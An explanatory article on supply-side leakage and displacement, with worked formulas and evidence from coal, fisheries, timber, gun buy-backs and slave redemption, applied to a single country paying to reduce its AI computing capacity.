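# Leakage and displacement when only one jurisdiction pays to cut supply

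## What is a one-jurisdiction supply cut, and when does it leak?

A supply-reduction scheme lowers the output of a good by retiring, buying out, capping or pausing the capacity that produces it. Governments have run such schemes for crops, farmland, livestock, fishing fleets and coal-fired power stations, sometimes to prop up prices and sometimes because production caused damage that the price didn't reflect. Most schemes bind only producers under the paying government's own law (the covered producers). Uncovered producers elsewhere sell into the same market and may expand to replace the lost output. Leakage is the part of the cut that they replace.

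A government that paid to cut its stock of AI computing power, or compute, would face the same difficulty. Compute can be measured in chips, operations per second or megawatts of data-centre power. A compute reduction is a deliberate cut in its stock, growth or use. The terms used to discuss such cuts come from farming, fishing and energy, and some of them don't fit chips well.

### What each instrument removes

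Paid retirement compensates an owner for closing a plant before the end of its working life. It removes only that site's remaining years of output, so closing a plant with twenty years left achieves far more than closing an identical one with two. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) counts severance pay, fees for breaking contracts, clean-up and the plant's lost future profits among the costs of closure. Governments mostly don't know how large those lost profits are, but owners do. If enough owners compete, an auction can reveal the amount, because an owner who asks for too much risks having to close later without compensation.

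A buy-back pays owners to give up equipment, licences or production rights permanently. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, issued guidance on fishing fleets in its *Recommendation of the Council on the Design and Implementation of Decommissioning Schemes* (2008), which it withdrew in 2017. The guidance covers purchases of vessels, permits, licences and other entitlements, and a scheme's effect depends on which of these the government buys. If it buys the boat but not the licence, the owner can fit out another boat. If it buys only the licence, the boat can fish elsewhere, and the licence may have been dormant anyway. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a chapter on past programmes, reports that licence-only purchases frequently remove boats that were hardly fishing. The OECD text separates capacity (what a fleet could catch at full use) from effort (the time and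 fishing power it actually spends), and scrapping an idle boat reduces only capacity.

A production quota cuts output for a year or a season but leaves every machine, licence and site in place, so output can return as soon as the quota lapses. A construction moratorium prevents new sites but lets existing plants keep running, and those plants may well gain from the lack of new competitors. Srivastav and Zaehringer point out that a phase-out has to both stop new plants and retire old ones, and that researchers have written much more about the first.

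*Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) proposes that a coalition of countries buy the rights to foreign fossil-fuel deposits and leave the fuel in the ground. The coalition should buy the deposits that cost the most to exploit. These sell cheaply because they would earn their owners little, and they are the ones a foreign country would open next if the world price rose. Once they are off the market, a small price rise brings out no new foreign supply, so the coalition can trim its own extraction without causing an increase elsewhere. In Harstad's model, supply-side leakage disappears if countries have first made every mutually beneficial trade in deposits, which is a demanding condition. Chips, unlike coal deposits, can be manufactured, so a government that bought up foreign chips would leave factories free to make more.

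### Gross cuts, net cuts and a worked example

Suppose that a scheme retires 100 units of output. Neighbouring producers inside the border respond by adding 10 units, and foreign producers add 50.

| Change in output | Units |
|---|---|
| The scheme retires (gross reduction) | −100 |
| Neighbours inside the border add (slippage) | +10 |
| Foreign producers add (leakage) | +50 |
| Total output changes by (net reduction) | −40 |

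The gross reduction is the output that the scheme removes, here 100 units. The net reduction is the fall in total output after everyone else has responded, here 40 units. If the government pays 1 million per retired unit, it spends 100 million, or 2.5 million per unit of net reduction. A ministry that reports only the cost per retired unit understates the cost per unit of net reduction by 60%.

The leakage rate is the share of the gross reduction that uncovered producers replace. In the example, it is 50 out of 100, or 50%. At 100%, total output would not fall. Slippage is replacement inside the covered jurisdiction, by participants or their neighbours, as when a farmer takes payment for resting one field and ploughs up the next. The slippage rate in the example is 10%.

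Slippage also occurs in fishing. *Buybacks in Fisheries*, from the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), notes that a smaller fleet can mean higher catch rates for the boats that stay. This mechanism mostly does not apply to compute, because chips do not draw on a common stock as boats do, although data centres in one region do compete for the same electricity.

Whether the 10 units count as slippage or leakage depends on which boundary the analyst uses. *Leakage effect*, a glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, allows for leakage at the level of a project, province, nation or world region. If a single province had run the scheme, its neighbours' 10 units would be leakage too. The distinction is useful mainly because the remedies differ. A national government can extend its own rules to the neighbours but not to foreign producers.

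Displacement is the movement of a particular activity, owner or machine from the covered area to another place. If 15 of the 50 foreign units come from machines that owners sold abroad after taking the payment, those 15 are both displacement and leakage. The other 35 are leakage only, because they come from foreign producers responding to a higher price. Displacement can also occur without leakage. If the new owners of the 15 machines scrap 15 equally productive ones to make room, the machines have moved but have not raised foreign output.

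The Wyss Academy's *New paper on Land-use spillovers from environmental policy interventions* (2025), a notice of a systematic review, describes these spillovers as unevenly defined and inconsistently measured. In *Focus on leakage and spillovers*, Meyfroidt, Börner and colleagues (2020) count a change as leakage only if the policy caused it, it affects the same outcome the policy targeted, and it works against the policy. Causation is the hardest condition to establish, because foreign output may rise after a scheme for unrelated reasons. Where researchers cannot establish the cause, Meyfroidt and colleagues prefer the weaker term "displacement".

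Leakage includes only the increase in foreign production that the scheme causes, so measuring it requires a baseline, an estimate of what output would have been without the scheme. If foreign production would have grown by 30 units anyway and it grew by 80, leakage is 50 units. Baselines can't be observed, and the IPCC (2014), the United Nations' climate-science panel, describes baseline scenarios as counterfactual constructions rather than predictions.

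How much the scheme removed also depends on the baseline. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* (2022) defines a cut in emissions as additional only if it would not have happened without the policy. According to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, several fishing buy-backs did poorly on this count because the boats offered were often old and in need of repair, and many of the sellers were close to retirement. Suppose 20 of the 100 units in the example were about to close anyway. The true gross reduction is then 80 units. If others still replace 60% of it, the net reduction is 32 units, at a little over 3.1 million each.

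Elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by 1%. If foreign producers supply 0.5% more when the price rises by 1%, their elasticity of supply is 0.5. In Mongabay's *Want to stop climate change buy fossil fuel deposits* (2012), Harstad explains that buying fossil fuel deposits works by making foreign supply less elastic, or less sensitive to the world price. A supply cut leaks most when foreign producers respond strongly to price and buyers hardly respond.

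A leakage rate can exceed 100% when it is measured in harm instead of output. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) raises this possibility for carbon. If each foreign unit emits two and a half times as much as a retired one, the 50 foreign units emit as much as 125 retired ones did. Leakage measured in carbon is then 125%, and emissions rise even though output has fallen by 40 units.

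### How the output comes back

Lost output can return by at least five routes:

- The owner takes the payment and reopens elsewhere, or moves into a line of business that the scheme leaves alone.
- The cut raises the price, and producers who never dealt with the scheme expand.
- Equipment that the scheme idles without scrapping goes to a buyer abroad, or back into use at home.
- Investors build more than they otherwise would, in the hope that a later buy-out will cover their losses.
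- A fixed overall cap turns one producer's exit into room for another.

Writers on forest protection distinguish activity leakage from market leakage. Ecosystem Marketplace's *Shades of REDD+*, which deals with payments for keeping forests standing, uses activity leakage to mean the direct movement of people, technology or capital, and market leakage to mean responses that occur through prices and land values. Activity leakage is in principle traceable, because someone can follow the boat or the owner. Market leakage is harder to trace, because a producer who expands in response to a higher price may have no link to the scheme in any register.

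Owners who hope for a later buy-out may build extra capacity before any scheme exists, which makes this effect easy to overlook. *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, by Clark, Munro and colleagues, describes this as a time-consistency problem, in which a government wants owners to believe that it will never pay again, but they have reason to doubt it. The paper finds that switching to tradable catch quotas (ITQs) cannot be relied on to solve this fully. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* adds that a buy-back can lead investors to expect that losses in the industry will always be limited, which attracts money that would otherwise have stayed away. The OECD guidance therefore recommends that schemes be one-off. Much the same worry applies to chips, since data-centre developers can anticipate a buy-out just as trawler owners can.

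Leakage through a cap requires a fixed limit on the total, and no such limit covers the world's computing power. Srivastav and Zaehringer describe this leakage, which they call a waterbed effect, for European coal. The European Union fixes the number of emission permits, so when a plant closes, it frees permits, their price falls and others emit more, unless the government cancels an equal number. A similar effect could occur in a region where grid connections are scarce and one data centre's closure lets the next applicant in the queue connect.

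### Chips, sites and use

An AI chip is an integrated circuit designed mainly for AI training, which sets a model's internal parameters, and inference, which runs the finished model. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses roughly this definition but also includes hardware that can be repurposed for AI. According to its commentary, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the draft relies on total computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100, an Nvidia chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second at a standard level of precision. Under the draft, any linked group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

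A data centre is the building or campus that houses such chips in networked servers, along with their power supply and cooling. Owners replace the chips more readily than the other parts, and a site with a large grid connection can outlast several generations of them. Operators usually describe a site's size in megawatts.

A compute reduction can therefore take three forms, which differ in what they leave in place. Retiring a chip destroys the machine but leaves an empty slot with power and cooling, where a newer chip can go. If replacement chips are faster, counting chips understates leakage. For example, if a scheme scraps 100 old chips and producers elsewhere install 50 that run twice as fast, the leakage rate is 50% in chips but 100% in operations per second.

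Closing a site removes the building and its power from use. The chips remain usable unless the scheme scraps them too, and at $31,000 each they are well worth shipping to a buyer abroad. The closure takes the grid connection out of use for longer, since a competitor cannot move it.

Limiting use reduces chips' running hours or rules out particular kinds of work, but leaves all the hardware in place. The crudest version is to switch chips off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions this for emergencies but regards a complete shutdown as potentially very costly, and prefers arrangements that let permitted work continue while ruling out large training runs. The draft treaty does this by banning new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²², while letting existing models keep running. Such a rule might barely reduce total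 computing, because chips barred from large-scale training could be used for inference. If only one country adopted it, the banned work could also leak without any hardware moving, because a developer could rent time on foreign chips over a network.

The forms also differ in how quickly a country could reverse them. The treaty's drafters consider the objection that leaving chips in existence makes the time to a breakout too short, since a state that abandoned the agreement could quickly start a large training run. Decommissioning the chips and their supply chain might delay a breakout by a decade or more. The drafters still chose to limit the chips' use, as a compromise between political viability and effectiveness, and they rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the limit.

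## How much of a cut should other producers replace?

In the worked example above, foreign producers replaced 50 of every 100 retired units, but that figure was an assumption. In theory, the share depends on how much of the world's supply the scheme leaves uncovered, how much a higher price increases foreign producers' output, and how much it reduces demand.

### Deriving the leakage rate

A supply cut raises the price. When the cut comes from a tax on energy extraction, the higher price leads foreign users to use less energy and foreign extractors to supply more (Weisbach 2023). Leakage is the increase in foreign supply as a share of the original cut.

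Let s be the uncovered producers' share of world output, e their elasticity of supply, and d the elasticity of world demand, written as a positive number. Suppose a scheme removes 1% of world output and the remaining covered producers keep their output fixed.

1. At the old price, buyers want 1% more than producers now make, so the price rises by some percentage, p.
2. Uncovered producers raise their own output by e·p percent. They make only a share s of the total, so this adds s·e·p percent to world output.
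3. Buyers cut their purchases by d·p percent.
4. The price stops rising when the extra supply and the lost demand fill the gap, which means that s·e·p + d·p = 1, or p = 1 / (s·e + d).
5. The leakage rate is the part of the gap that uncovered producers fill: **s·e / (s·e + d)**.

Doubling the cut to 2% doubles every response but does not change the leakage rate, if the cut is still small enough for the elasticities to stay constant.

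The leakage rate depends only on the ratio of s·e to d. If producers and buyers both become twice as responsive, the price rises half as much and the leakage rate doesn't change. Small size alone doesn't expose a country to complete leakage. As its share of world output shrinks towards zero, s approaches 1 and leakage approaches e / (e + d), which is 50% if the two elasticities are equal. The price rise may be too small for anyone to notice, but it reduces consumption across the whole world market.

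### Three markets

In each row of this table, the scheme's jurisdiction produces a fifth of world output, so s = 0.8.

| Market | e | d | Price rise from a 1% cut | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers and buyers both adjust moderately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1% | 44% |
| Producers expand easily, buyers can hardly do without | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0% | 80% |
| Producers are at full capacity, buyers can economise | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.9% | 7% |

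The 44% case could describe a fuel market over several years, long enough for drillers to open some new wells and users to save some energy. Winchester and Rausch report in *A Numerical Investigation of the Potential for Negative Emissions Leakage* that large economic models typically assume supply elasticities of 0.5 to 0.8 for natural gas and 0.8 to 1.2 for coal. With a coal elasticity of 1 and the same demand elasticity of 0.5, leakage would be 62%.

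The 80% case is closer to a staple crop or construction timber. Plenty of other land can grow it, and buyers won't go without it because the price rises a few percent. According to slides by Murray, harvests elsewhere offset 84% of a reduction in federal timber harvests in the US Pacific Northwest. If the formula held exactly there, s·e would have been about five times d. But timber leakage is not always this high. *Measuring leakage from carbon projects in open economies* (2004), a study of halting timber harvests in Bolivia, estimated leakage at between 5% and 42%, with the lowest leakage when demand was most elastic. For forest carbon programmes within the United States, *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs* (Murray, McCarl and Lee, 2004) found leakage ranging from minimal to more than 90%, depending on the activity and the region.

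In the 7% case, uncovered factories are already at full capacity and new ones take years to build, so almost all of the adjustment comes from buyers purchasing less. Advanced chips may fit this description for a time. But leakage can be high even when factories are full. If buyers were equally unresponsive, with d also at 0.05, each 1% cut would raise the price by 11% and leakage would return to 44%.

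All of these figures apply only if a cap stops the covered producers who stay in business from expanding. Without a cap, those producers respond to the higher price just as uncovered producers do, so s is effectively 1. In the first market, total replacement rises from 44% to 50%, of which 40 points are leakage abroad and 10 points are slippage at home. The cap matters more when the scheme covers more of the market. If the covered jurisdiction produced four-fifths of world output instead of one-fifth, replacement would be 17% with a cap and still 50% without one.

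### Buying on the open market

A government could also buy the good on the open market and destroy it or lock it away. This adds to demand, though it resembles a supply cut, and the price rises until new production plus the purchases other buyers forgo equal the amount the government buys. Every producer is free to respond, so s is 1, and the newly produced share of the government's purchase is e / (e + d). If both elasticities are 0.5, half of what the government buys would not otherwise have been produced.

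The same problem arose around 2000, when charities were buying the freedom of people enslaved in Sudan and critics feared that the money would encourage more captures. Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger analysed the question in *Some Simple Analytics of Slave Redemption* (2007), and *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (Rogers and Swinnerton, 2004) redraws their diagram. In the diagram, the charities' purchases raise the price. Slaveholders then hold fewer people, as intended, but raiders capture more, so more people in total spend some time in slavery. The number of people the charities free equals the fall in the number held plus the rise in the number captured.

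An economics textbook by Cowen and Tabarrok uses illustrative numbers for a programme in which charities buy people out of slavery. Before the programme, slaveholders buy 1,000 people a year at $15 each. The programme doubles the price to $30, which cuts slaveholders' purchases to 600 but raises captures to 2,200. The charities free 1,600 people, but 1,200 of them would never have been captured without the programme, so the net reduction is 400 and the offset is 75%. Measured from the starting point, the 100% rise in price increased supply by 120% and reduced slaveholders' demand by 40%, so the elasticities are 1.2 and 0.4, and the formula also gives an offset of 75%.

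The offset can't exceed 100% in this framework. Bunzl, a philosopher who was reluctant to donate because he feared doing net harm, reports that economists told him buying ten people's freedom leads to at most ten new enslavements, and probably fewer. He adds that this treats two people enslaved for six months each as no worse than one person enslaved for a year, which may be false if the worst violence happens at capture. Similarly, buying up an ordinary good on the open market raises production even while lowering use. If making the good does damage, or if the revenue pays for new factories, the purchase does harm that the net figure leaves out.

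Cowen and Tabarrok also discuss a purchase that achieves nothing locally. The police in Washington, D.C., bought more than 6,000 guns in 1999 and 2000. In the textbook's stylised version, the police buy 5,000 cheap guns, sellers bring in another 5,000 from the rest of the country at an unchanged price of $84, and residents go on trading 1,000 a year as before. Supply to one city is close to perfectly elastic because the national stock is so large. The national stock may still have fallen by part of the 5,000, because the replacement guns came from elsewhere in the country.

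Rogers and Swinnerton change one assumption: buyers and sellers need time to find each other. A raider with a one-in-twelve chance of finding a buyer each month expects to wait a year for a sale. Raiders keep capturing people until the cost of one more capture equals the expected value of the sale, discounted for the wait. In their notation,

p\*·F(B/S) = C(S),

where p\* is the bargained price, B the number of buyers, S the number of raiders with someone to sell, F the discount for waiting and C the cost of capture. If R charitable buyers enter the market, the left-hand side becomes p\*·F((B + R)/S). Sales now happen sooner, so capture pays better and raiders do more of it, even if the price doesn't move at all.

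In Rogers and Swinnerton's model, a steady price is not evidence that the Sudanese programmes did no harm, although their defenders had cited the steady price of about $50 as such evidence. It may even be a bad sign. Existing holders value forced labour at more than the going rate, so a buyer who offers only that rate buys only from raiders and never reaches people already in forced labour. A higher offer can draw existing holders into the market, where their competition with raiders may reduce new captures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should you buy freedom for slaves?* instead lists overpayment among the reasons why such purchases might fail to reduce slavery. In the model, the effect of a generous offer depends on whether it is high enough to bring out existing holders and, if so, how far above that level it goes.

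The other concern in the blog post, that sellers keep the inventory that earns them most and restock if someone buys part of it, applies more directly to machinery. A government that bought AI chips at the list price would mostly get new or idle ones. To get chips out of working data centres, it would have to pay what the chips earn there and then stop the owners from ordering replacements.

Buying capacity instead of output doesn't add to demand for the product, but it still raises the price. When buyers permanently retire oil and gas reserves, the Ivey Energy Centre explains, the price rises, deposits that were not worth developing become profitable, and total supply falls by less than the amount retired.

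### This year and ten years on

A factory already at full output can't produce more this month at any price. Within a year its owner can add shifts or postpone maintenance, and within several years build another factory. The supply elasticity and the leakage rate therefore depend on how long producers have to respond. In the market with full factories, leakage starts at 7%. If new plants open after three years and raise e from 0.05 to 1, leakage rises to 62% and averages about 45% over the first ten years. A government therefore gets nearly all of the cut it pays for if it wants a three-year delay, but well under half if it wants a permanent reduction.

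Buyers also adapt over time by redesigning products or finding substitutes, which lowers leakage. If d doubled from 0.5 to 1 while the new plants were opening, long-run leakage would be 44% instead of 62%. So leakage rises over time only if supply's responsiveness to price grows faster than demand's. That seems likely when buyers depend on the good and the main obstacle to new supply is construction time. Investors must also expect the higher price to last, and a one-year quota gives them little reason to build.

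The Bolivian timber study fits this pattern, since capital shortages affected its leakage estimates only when it measured benefits over a shorter period. Cowen and Tabarrok see a similar effect in Sudan, where prices first appeared to rise and soon began to fall, as they would if supply became more elastic. They call the price data unreliable and fragmentary, and Rogers and Swinnerton's argument gives another reason not to rely on the data.

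Leakage can also start high if uncovered producers have idle plants or can bring in equipment quickly, as oil companies can with drilling rigs. Long-run leakage disappears if uncovered producers own a fixed stock that they will eventually sell in full, because a higher price then changes when they sell but not how much. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2024) discuss such "Hotelling dynamics" as a case in which leakage from oil cuts could be zero. This exception doesn't apply to chips, because manufactured goods don't come from a fixed stock.

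### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes one world price, but freight costs, tariffs and export controls separate home prices from foreign ones. If the price rises at home but barely moves abroad, foreign producers have little reason to expand, and leakage falls. Any uncapped domestic producers face a larger price rise than they would in an open market, so slippage grows.

It also assumes identical goods. When buyers consider the foreign product a poor substitute, they pay more for the home product or go without, which again reduces leakage. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* (2007) cites a review by Sijm and colleagues, which concluded that transport costs, local market conditions, product variety and incomplete information all favour local production, so carbon leakage was unlikely to be substantial in practice.

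Market power can raise or lower leakage. A dominant foreign producer may hold its output steady to benefit from the higher price, which lowers leakage. A cartel that defends a target price will replace whatever volume the scheme removes, so leakage will be close to 100%.

The derivation also assumes that uncovered producers respond only to the price. A real scheme may also release workers, money and machines that move abroad and make foreign production cheaper. Winchester and Rausch tested a similar effect in a model where one of two regions taxes carbon. Some theorists had argued that letting capital and labour move between regions would reduce leakage, because the taxed region would draw them in to replace fossil fuels, but it did so in only 35 of 2,700 runs. These runs modelled a carbon tax rather than a buy-out, and their larger model of the US economy showed little effect either way,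 so this is weak support for expecting displacement to add much to the formula's figure.

### Leakage above 100%

Leakage stays below 100% as long as producers need a higher price to expand and customers buy less at a higher price. Total output can rise only if the price ends up lower than it began or the scheme increases demand.

Economies of scale can lower the price. Suppose home factories close and their customers move to a foreign competitor, whose plants double in size and whose unit costs fall by 15%. If the competitor passes on enough of the saving, buyers pay less than before and buy more. In an industry with few firms, each may also build more than is needed to fill the gap, in order to claim the market before its rivals do.

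A permanent buy-back can also increase demand, much as the hope of a buy-out encourages owners to overbuild. Cowen and Tabarrok point out that people have more reason to buy a new gun if they know the police will always buy it back when it is old, because this insures them against its loss of value.

The best-known leakage estimate above 100% comes from a model of climate policy. In *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, Babiker (2005) modelled a world economy in which energy-intensive industries consist of a few large firms with increasing returns to scale. Leakage reached 130% under some market structures, meaning that emissions limits in industrialised countries raised the world total. The IPCC reports that Babiker's results ranged from 25% to 130%, and attributes the high estimates to increasing returns, strategic behaviour and the assumption that firms everywhere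 make identical products.

The IPCC thought the high results unlikely in practice. For leakage to be that high, most of the savings would have to come from energy-intensive traded industries moving abroad, rather than from power stations or homes, which can't move. These industries account for only 15% to 20% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions, and governments tend to exempt them. Two other models that the IPCC reviewed, with more conventional assumptions, gave ranges of 5% to 15% and 6% to 17%. A detailed model of the cement industry estimated production leakage at 29% for a permit price of about $50 a tonne of carbon dioxide.

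Babiker's range can't serve as an estimate for a buy-out because it concerns limits on emissions, not on production. It also counts carbon, and part of it may reflect dirtier factories abroad. Resources for the Future's *Partners, Not Rivals* explains that a cut in supply leaks by raising the world price of fuel, while a cut in demand leaks by lowering it. The supply elasticity therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. In Winchester and Rausch's simple model, if the world's fuel supply is fixed, a carbon tax in one region moves fuel use to the other, whereas a production cut in the same market would have no leakage. The relocation of factories is the part of Babiker's model that resembles a buy-out, since in both cases home plants lose output and foreign plants can gain it.

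If a jurisdiction cuts its consumption and production by the same number of barrels, the two opposite price effects cancel. There is then no gap in step 1 of the derivation, so the price does not change. Resources for the Future argues on these grounds that matched cuts avoid leakage in standard economic theory.

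## How is leakage measured?

Nobody can observe the baseline, so researchers have to estimate the leakage rate. They put elasticities into the formula above, simulate a whole sector or economy, compare covered places with uncovered ones, or trace owners and equipment. Much of the practical experience comes from forestry, where landowners sell credits for the carbon their trees keep out of the air and are supposed to deduct leakage from the total.

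### Estimated elasticities

To use the formula, analysts need the uncovered producers' share of output and the elasticities of supply and demand. They estimate the elasticities from past prices and quantities, or borrow them from studies of other regions. Murray and colleagues adapted the formula to forests that a government closes to logging. They multiply the result by the ratio of carbon lost per unit of timber cut elsewhere to carbon saved per unit in the closed forest. Suppose both elasticities are 1, the closed forest used to supply a tenth as much timber as the other forests, and all the forests hold the same amount of carbon per unit of timber. Leakage is then just under 48%. If the replacement timber came from forests with half as much carbon per unit, leakage would be about 24%.

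They also add a term for timber that buyers can't easily replace, which lowers leakage, but they warn against using it too freely. Mahogany has few close substitutes, but a buyer who can't get it from one site in Bolivia can try another site, or Brazil. Buyers without a good substitute keep buying at higher prices, so the rarity of a species may even raise leakage.

A common mistake is to use the elasticity of demand for one country's exports instead of the elasticity of world demand. Suppose a country supplies 1% of the world's timber, and world supply and demand both have an elasticity of 1. Demand for that country's exports has an elasticity of about 200, because foreign buyers can easily switch suppliers. Using 200 in the formula gives leakage of 0.5%, whereas using the world elasticity gives about 50%. The lower figure is roughly right for leakage within the country, where the price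 barely changes, but it leaves out leakage to the rest of the world.

Murray and colleagues tested the formula on the 1990s US restrictions on logging old-growth federal forests, the source of the 84% figure above. Wear and Murray had used a statistical model of the North American lumber market to simulate the effect of losing about 2.1 billion board feet a year from federal land in the West. Private owners in the West replaced 43% of the loss. Adding the US South raised the figure to 58%, and adding Canada raised it to 84%. Murray and colleagues then put that model's elasticities (0.46 for supply and 0.06 for demand) into the formula, which gave 87%. They describe this as a close match between prediction and observation. But both numbers come from the same statistical model, so the match shows that the formula approximates the model well but doesn't test whether the model is right.

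Uncertainty about elasticities can change leakage estimates substantially. *Avoiding leakage from nature-based offsets by design* (Filewod and McCarney, 2023) applied the formula to a forest project in British Columbia and estimated leakage of 69%, while the project had deducted about 11% from its recent credits. Changing the elasticities by 25% gave estimates from 58% to about 78%, and published estimates of these elasticities for individual regions differ by up to a factor of a hundred.

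### Simulating a whole sector

A simulation represents many producers and buyers, with their costs, land and trade links. The analyst solves for prices and output without the scheme, then again with it. Murray and colleagues needed a simulation because their simple formula doesn't account for landowners who can switch between timber and crops, or for a programme that stores carbon now but may release it decades later.

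Their model, FASOM, divides the United States into 11 regions and finds the pattern of land use, planting and harvests that maximises the combined gains of producers and consumers. It gives results for each decade from 2000 to 2070. For each policy, they compared the extra carbon on the targeted land with the extra carbon on all land, discounting future carbon at 4% a year. If the targeted land gains 100 tonnes and all land gains 60, leakage is 40%.

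| Policy simulated | Lowest leakage | Highest leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Close mature forest to logging | 16% (Pacific Northwest, west side) | 68% (South-Central) |
| Stop forest from becoming farmland, no logging allowed | 9% (Pacific Northwest, east side) | 92% (Lake States) |
| Stop forest from becoming farmland, logging allowed | −4% (Corn Belt) | 73% (Lake States) |
| Plant trees on 10 million acres of farmland | 18% (Lake States) | 43% (South-Central) |
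| Pay for new forest and charge for clearing, nationwide | 7% | 17% |

Carbon density explains part of this spread. Closing old forest in the Pacific Northwest sends loggers to younger forests that hold less carbon, while closing forest in the South sends them to forests that hold more. In the Lake States, protecting some tracts from clearance for farming mostly leads landowners to clear others. Letting owners log the protected land reduces leakage there, because fewer harvests move elsewhere, but the protected land also stores less carbon. Tree-planting programmes leak most in the South, where owners already plant heavily and a subsidised programme displaces some of the planting they would have done anyway. Leakage is low in the last row because charging for clearance blocks one of its main routes. The negative figure may reflect better forest management elsewhere, encouraged by higher timber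 prices, but Murray and colleagues advise against reading much into one small result.

For old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest, the lumber model puts leakage at 84% and FASOM puts it at 16%. Some of the gap arises because the lumber model measures leakage in timber and FASOM measures it in carbon. FASOM also leaves out leakage to other countries, while Canada alone accounts for 27 of the lumber model's 84 percentage points.

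A newer study, *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry* (Daigneault, Sohngen and colleagues, 2025), models the whole world's forests. It found that harvest leakage was nearly always positive but that carbon leakage was sometimes negative. In preliminary figures from Daigneault's slides (2024), carbon leakage averaged 37% when owners delayed harvests and −5% when they set forest aside permanently. The Nature Conservancy's *Forest Carbon Projects May Help More Than We Thought* attributes the low figure for set-asides to stronger price signals, which encourage owners elsewhere to conserve or improve their forests. The Conservancy, an environmental charity, co-wrote the study, and the study's authors are helping to build a leakage tool for a carbon-credit standard, so they have a stake in the results. Filewod and McCarney's review puts typical model estimates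 for stopping harvests in rich countries at 70% to 80% or more.

Little of the optimistic result applies to chips. When prices rise, forest owners may plant trees, which store carbon, but chip makers just make more chips. Harvest leakage is the closer comparison for a compute reduction because both are measured by output.

Simulation results, like the formula's, can depend heavily on assumed elasticities. The Conservancy describes the new study's results as fairly robust to changes in the model's assumptions, while Filewod and McCarney stress how far small changes can shift the results of such models in general.

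### Comparing covered and uncovered places

Statistical comparisons need output figures for the covered and uncovered groups, ideally for several years before the scheme. The standard method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the uncovered group's output from the change in the covered group's. It assumes that the two would have followed parallel paths without the scheme. It also assumes that the scheme does not affect output in the uncovered group, which is false if there is leakage.

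Suppose that without the scheme neither group's output would have changed:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered output | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Uncovered output | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Total | 200 | 190 | −10 |

The method subtracts the change in uncovered output (+10) from the change in covered output (−20) and gives a fall of 30. The scheme actually lowered covered output by 20 and total output by 10, so leakage was 50%. The estimate is too large because it adds the leaked output to the reduction. If uncovered producers had replaced all the lost output and reached 120, the method would have given a fall of 40 even though total output hadn't fallen.

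Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that if a policy affects the comparison group, the estimate of its effect is biased in the opposite direction. He proposes sorting uncovered places into rings by distance from the covered area, such as 0 to 20 miles, 20 to 40 and 40 to 60, and using only places beyond the outermost ring as the comparison group. This gives a separate estimate of the spillover in each ring. The choice of comparison group may explain a disagreement about Empowerment Zones, a US programme of business incentives in poor neighbourhoods. Busso and colleagues used distant neighbourhoods and found that the zones reduced poverty. Neumark and Kolko used neighbourhoods within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect, as would happen if the benefits had spilled over the boundary.

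Rings work if effects fade with distance. Butts says they fail when a shock spreads through the whole economy, as a change in a world price does. It then matters whether the comparison group belongs to the same market. In *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, Minton and Mulligan (2024) give the example of cigarette taxes. Comparisons between US states found that a $1 tax raised the shop price by about $1. But if manufacturers set one wholesale price for the country, a tax in one state also changes prices in the states used for comparison, and the comparison misses that part of the effect.

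Studying a smaller scheme doesn't make leakage much easier to measure. Suppose a scheme covers one of a hundred equal producers and cuts its output by 20 units, while the other 99 add a total of 10 units. Each adds about 0.1, so comparing the covered producer with an uncovered one gives a fall of about 20.1, close to the true 20. Leakage is still 50%, but each producer's increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

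Minton and Mulligan solve this by using a second comparison group from outside the market. In the table's example, suppose a third region trades in a separate market and its output stays at 100. Measured against that region, covered output fell by 20 and uncovered output rose by 10, which gives the correct leakage of 50%. This method works only if the third region is a good guide to what would have happened in the other two without the policy. If the third region's output had grown to 104, the same data would imply a cut of 24, an increase of 6 and leakage of 25%.

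When a good has a single world market, there may be no unaffected region to compare against. AI chips come close to this because buyers almost everywhere depend on the same few manufacturers. An evaluator can then use a model of the whole market, with the weaknesses described above, or forecast each producer's output from data collected before the scheme. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, tested forecasting on simulated policies in 200 randomly chosen US counties, with effects that spread to neighbouring counties. A wrong guess about which neighbours were affected biased the usual comparison with unaffected counties, but the forecast-based estimate of the policy's total effect didn't depend on that guess. Forecasting relies on past patterns continuing, which Celli and colleagues consider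 hard to defend over long periods.

Fast growth makes forecasting even harder. Suppose a scheme retires 20 units of compute, and foreign compute grows from 100 to 200 units, as it would have without the scheme. An evaluator who had forecast 190 units would attribute the extra 10 to the scheme and estimate leakage at 50%, when there was none.

### Tracing owners, machines and goods

Tracing starts with a list of the covered owners, sites and machines. Investigators follow these through company registers, customs records or satellite images, and check whether each one that moved added capacity in its new location or replaced something there. For nature reserves, researchers often measure clearance in a surrounding buffer zone instead of following individuals.

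Tracing misses producers who respond only to the price, so in the first worked example a perfect register would record only 15 of the 50 foreign units. Similarly, a chip register could follow used chips to a foreign data centre, but it couldn't show which of a factory's new chips were made because of the scheme.

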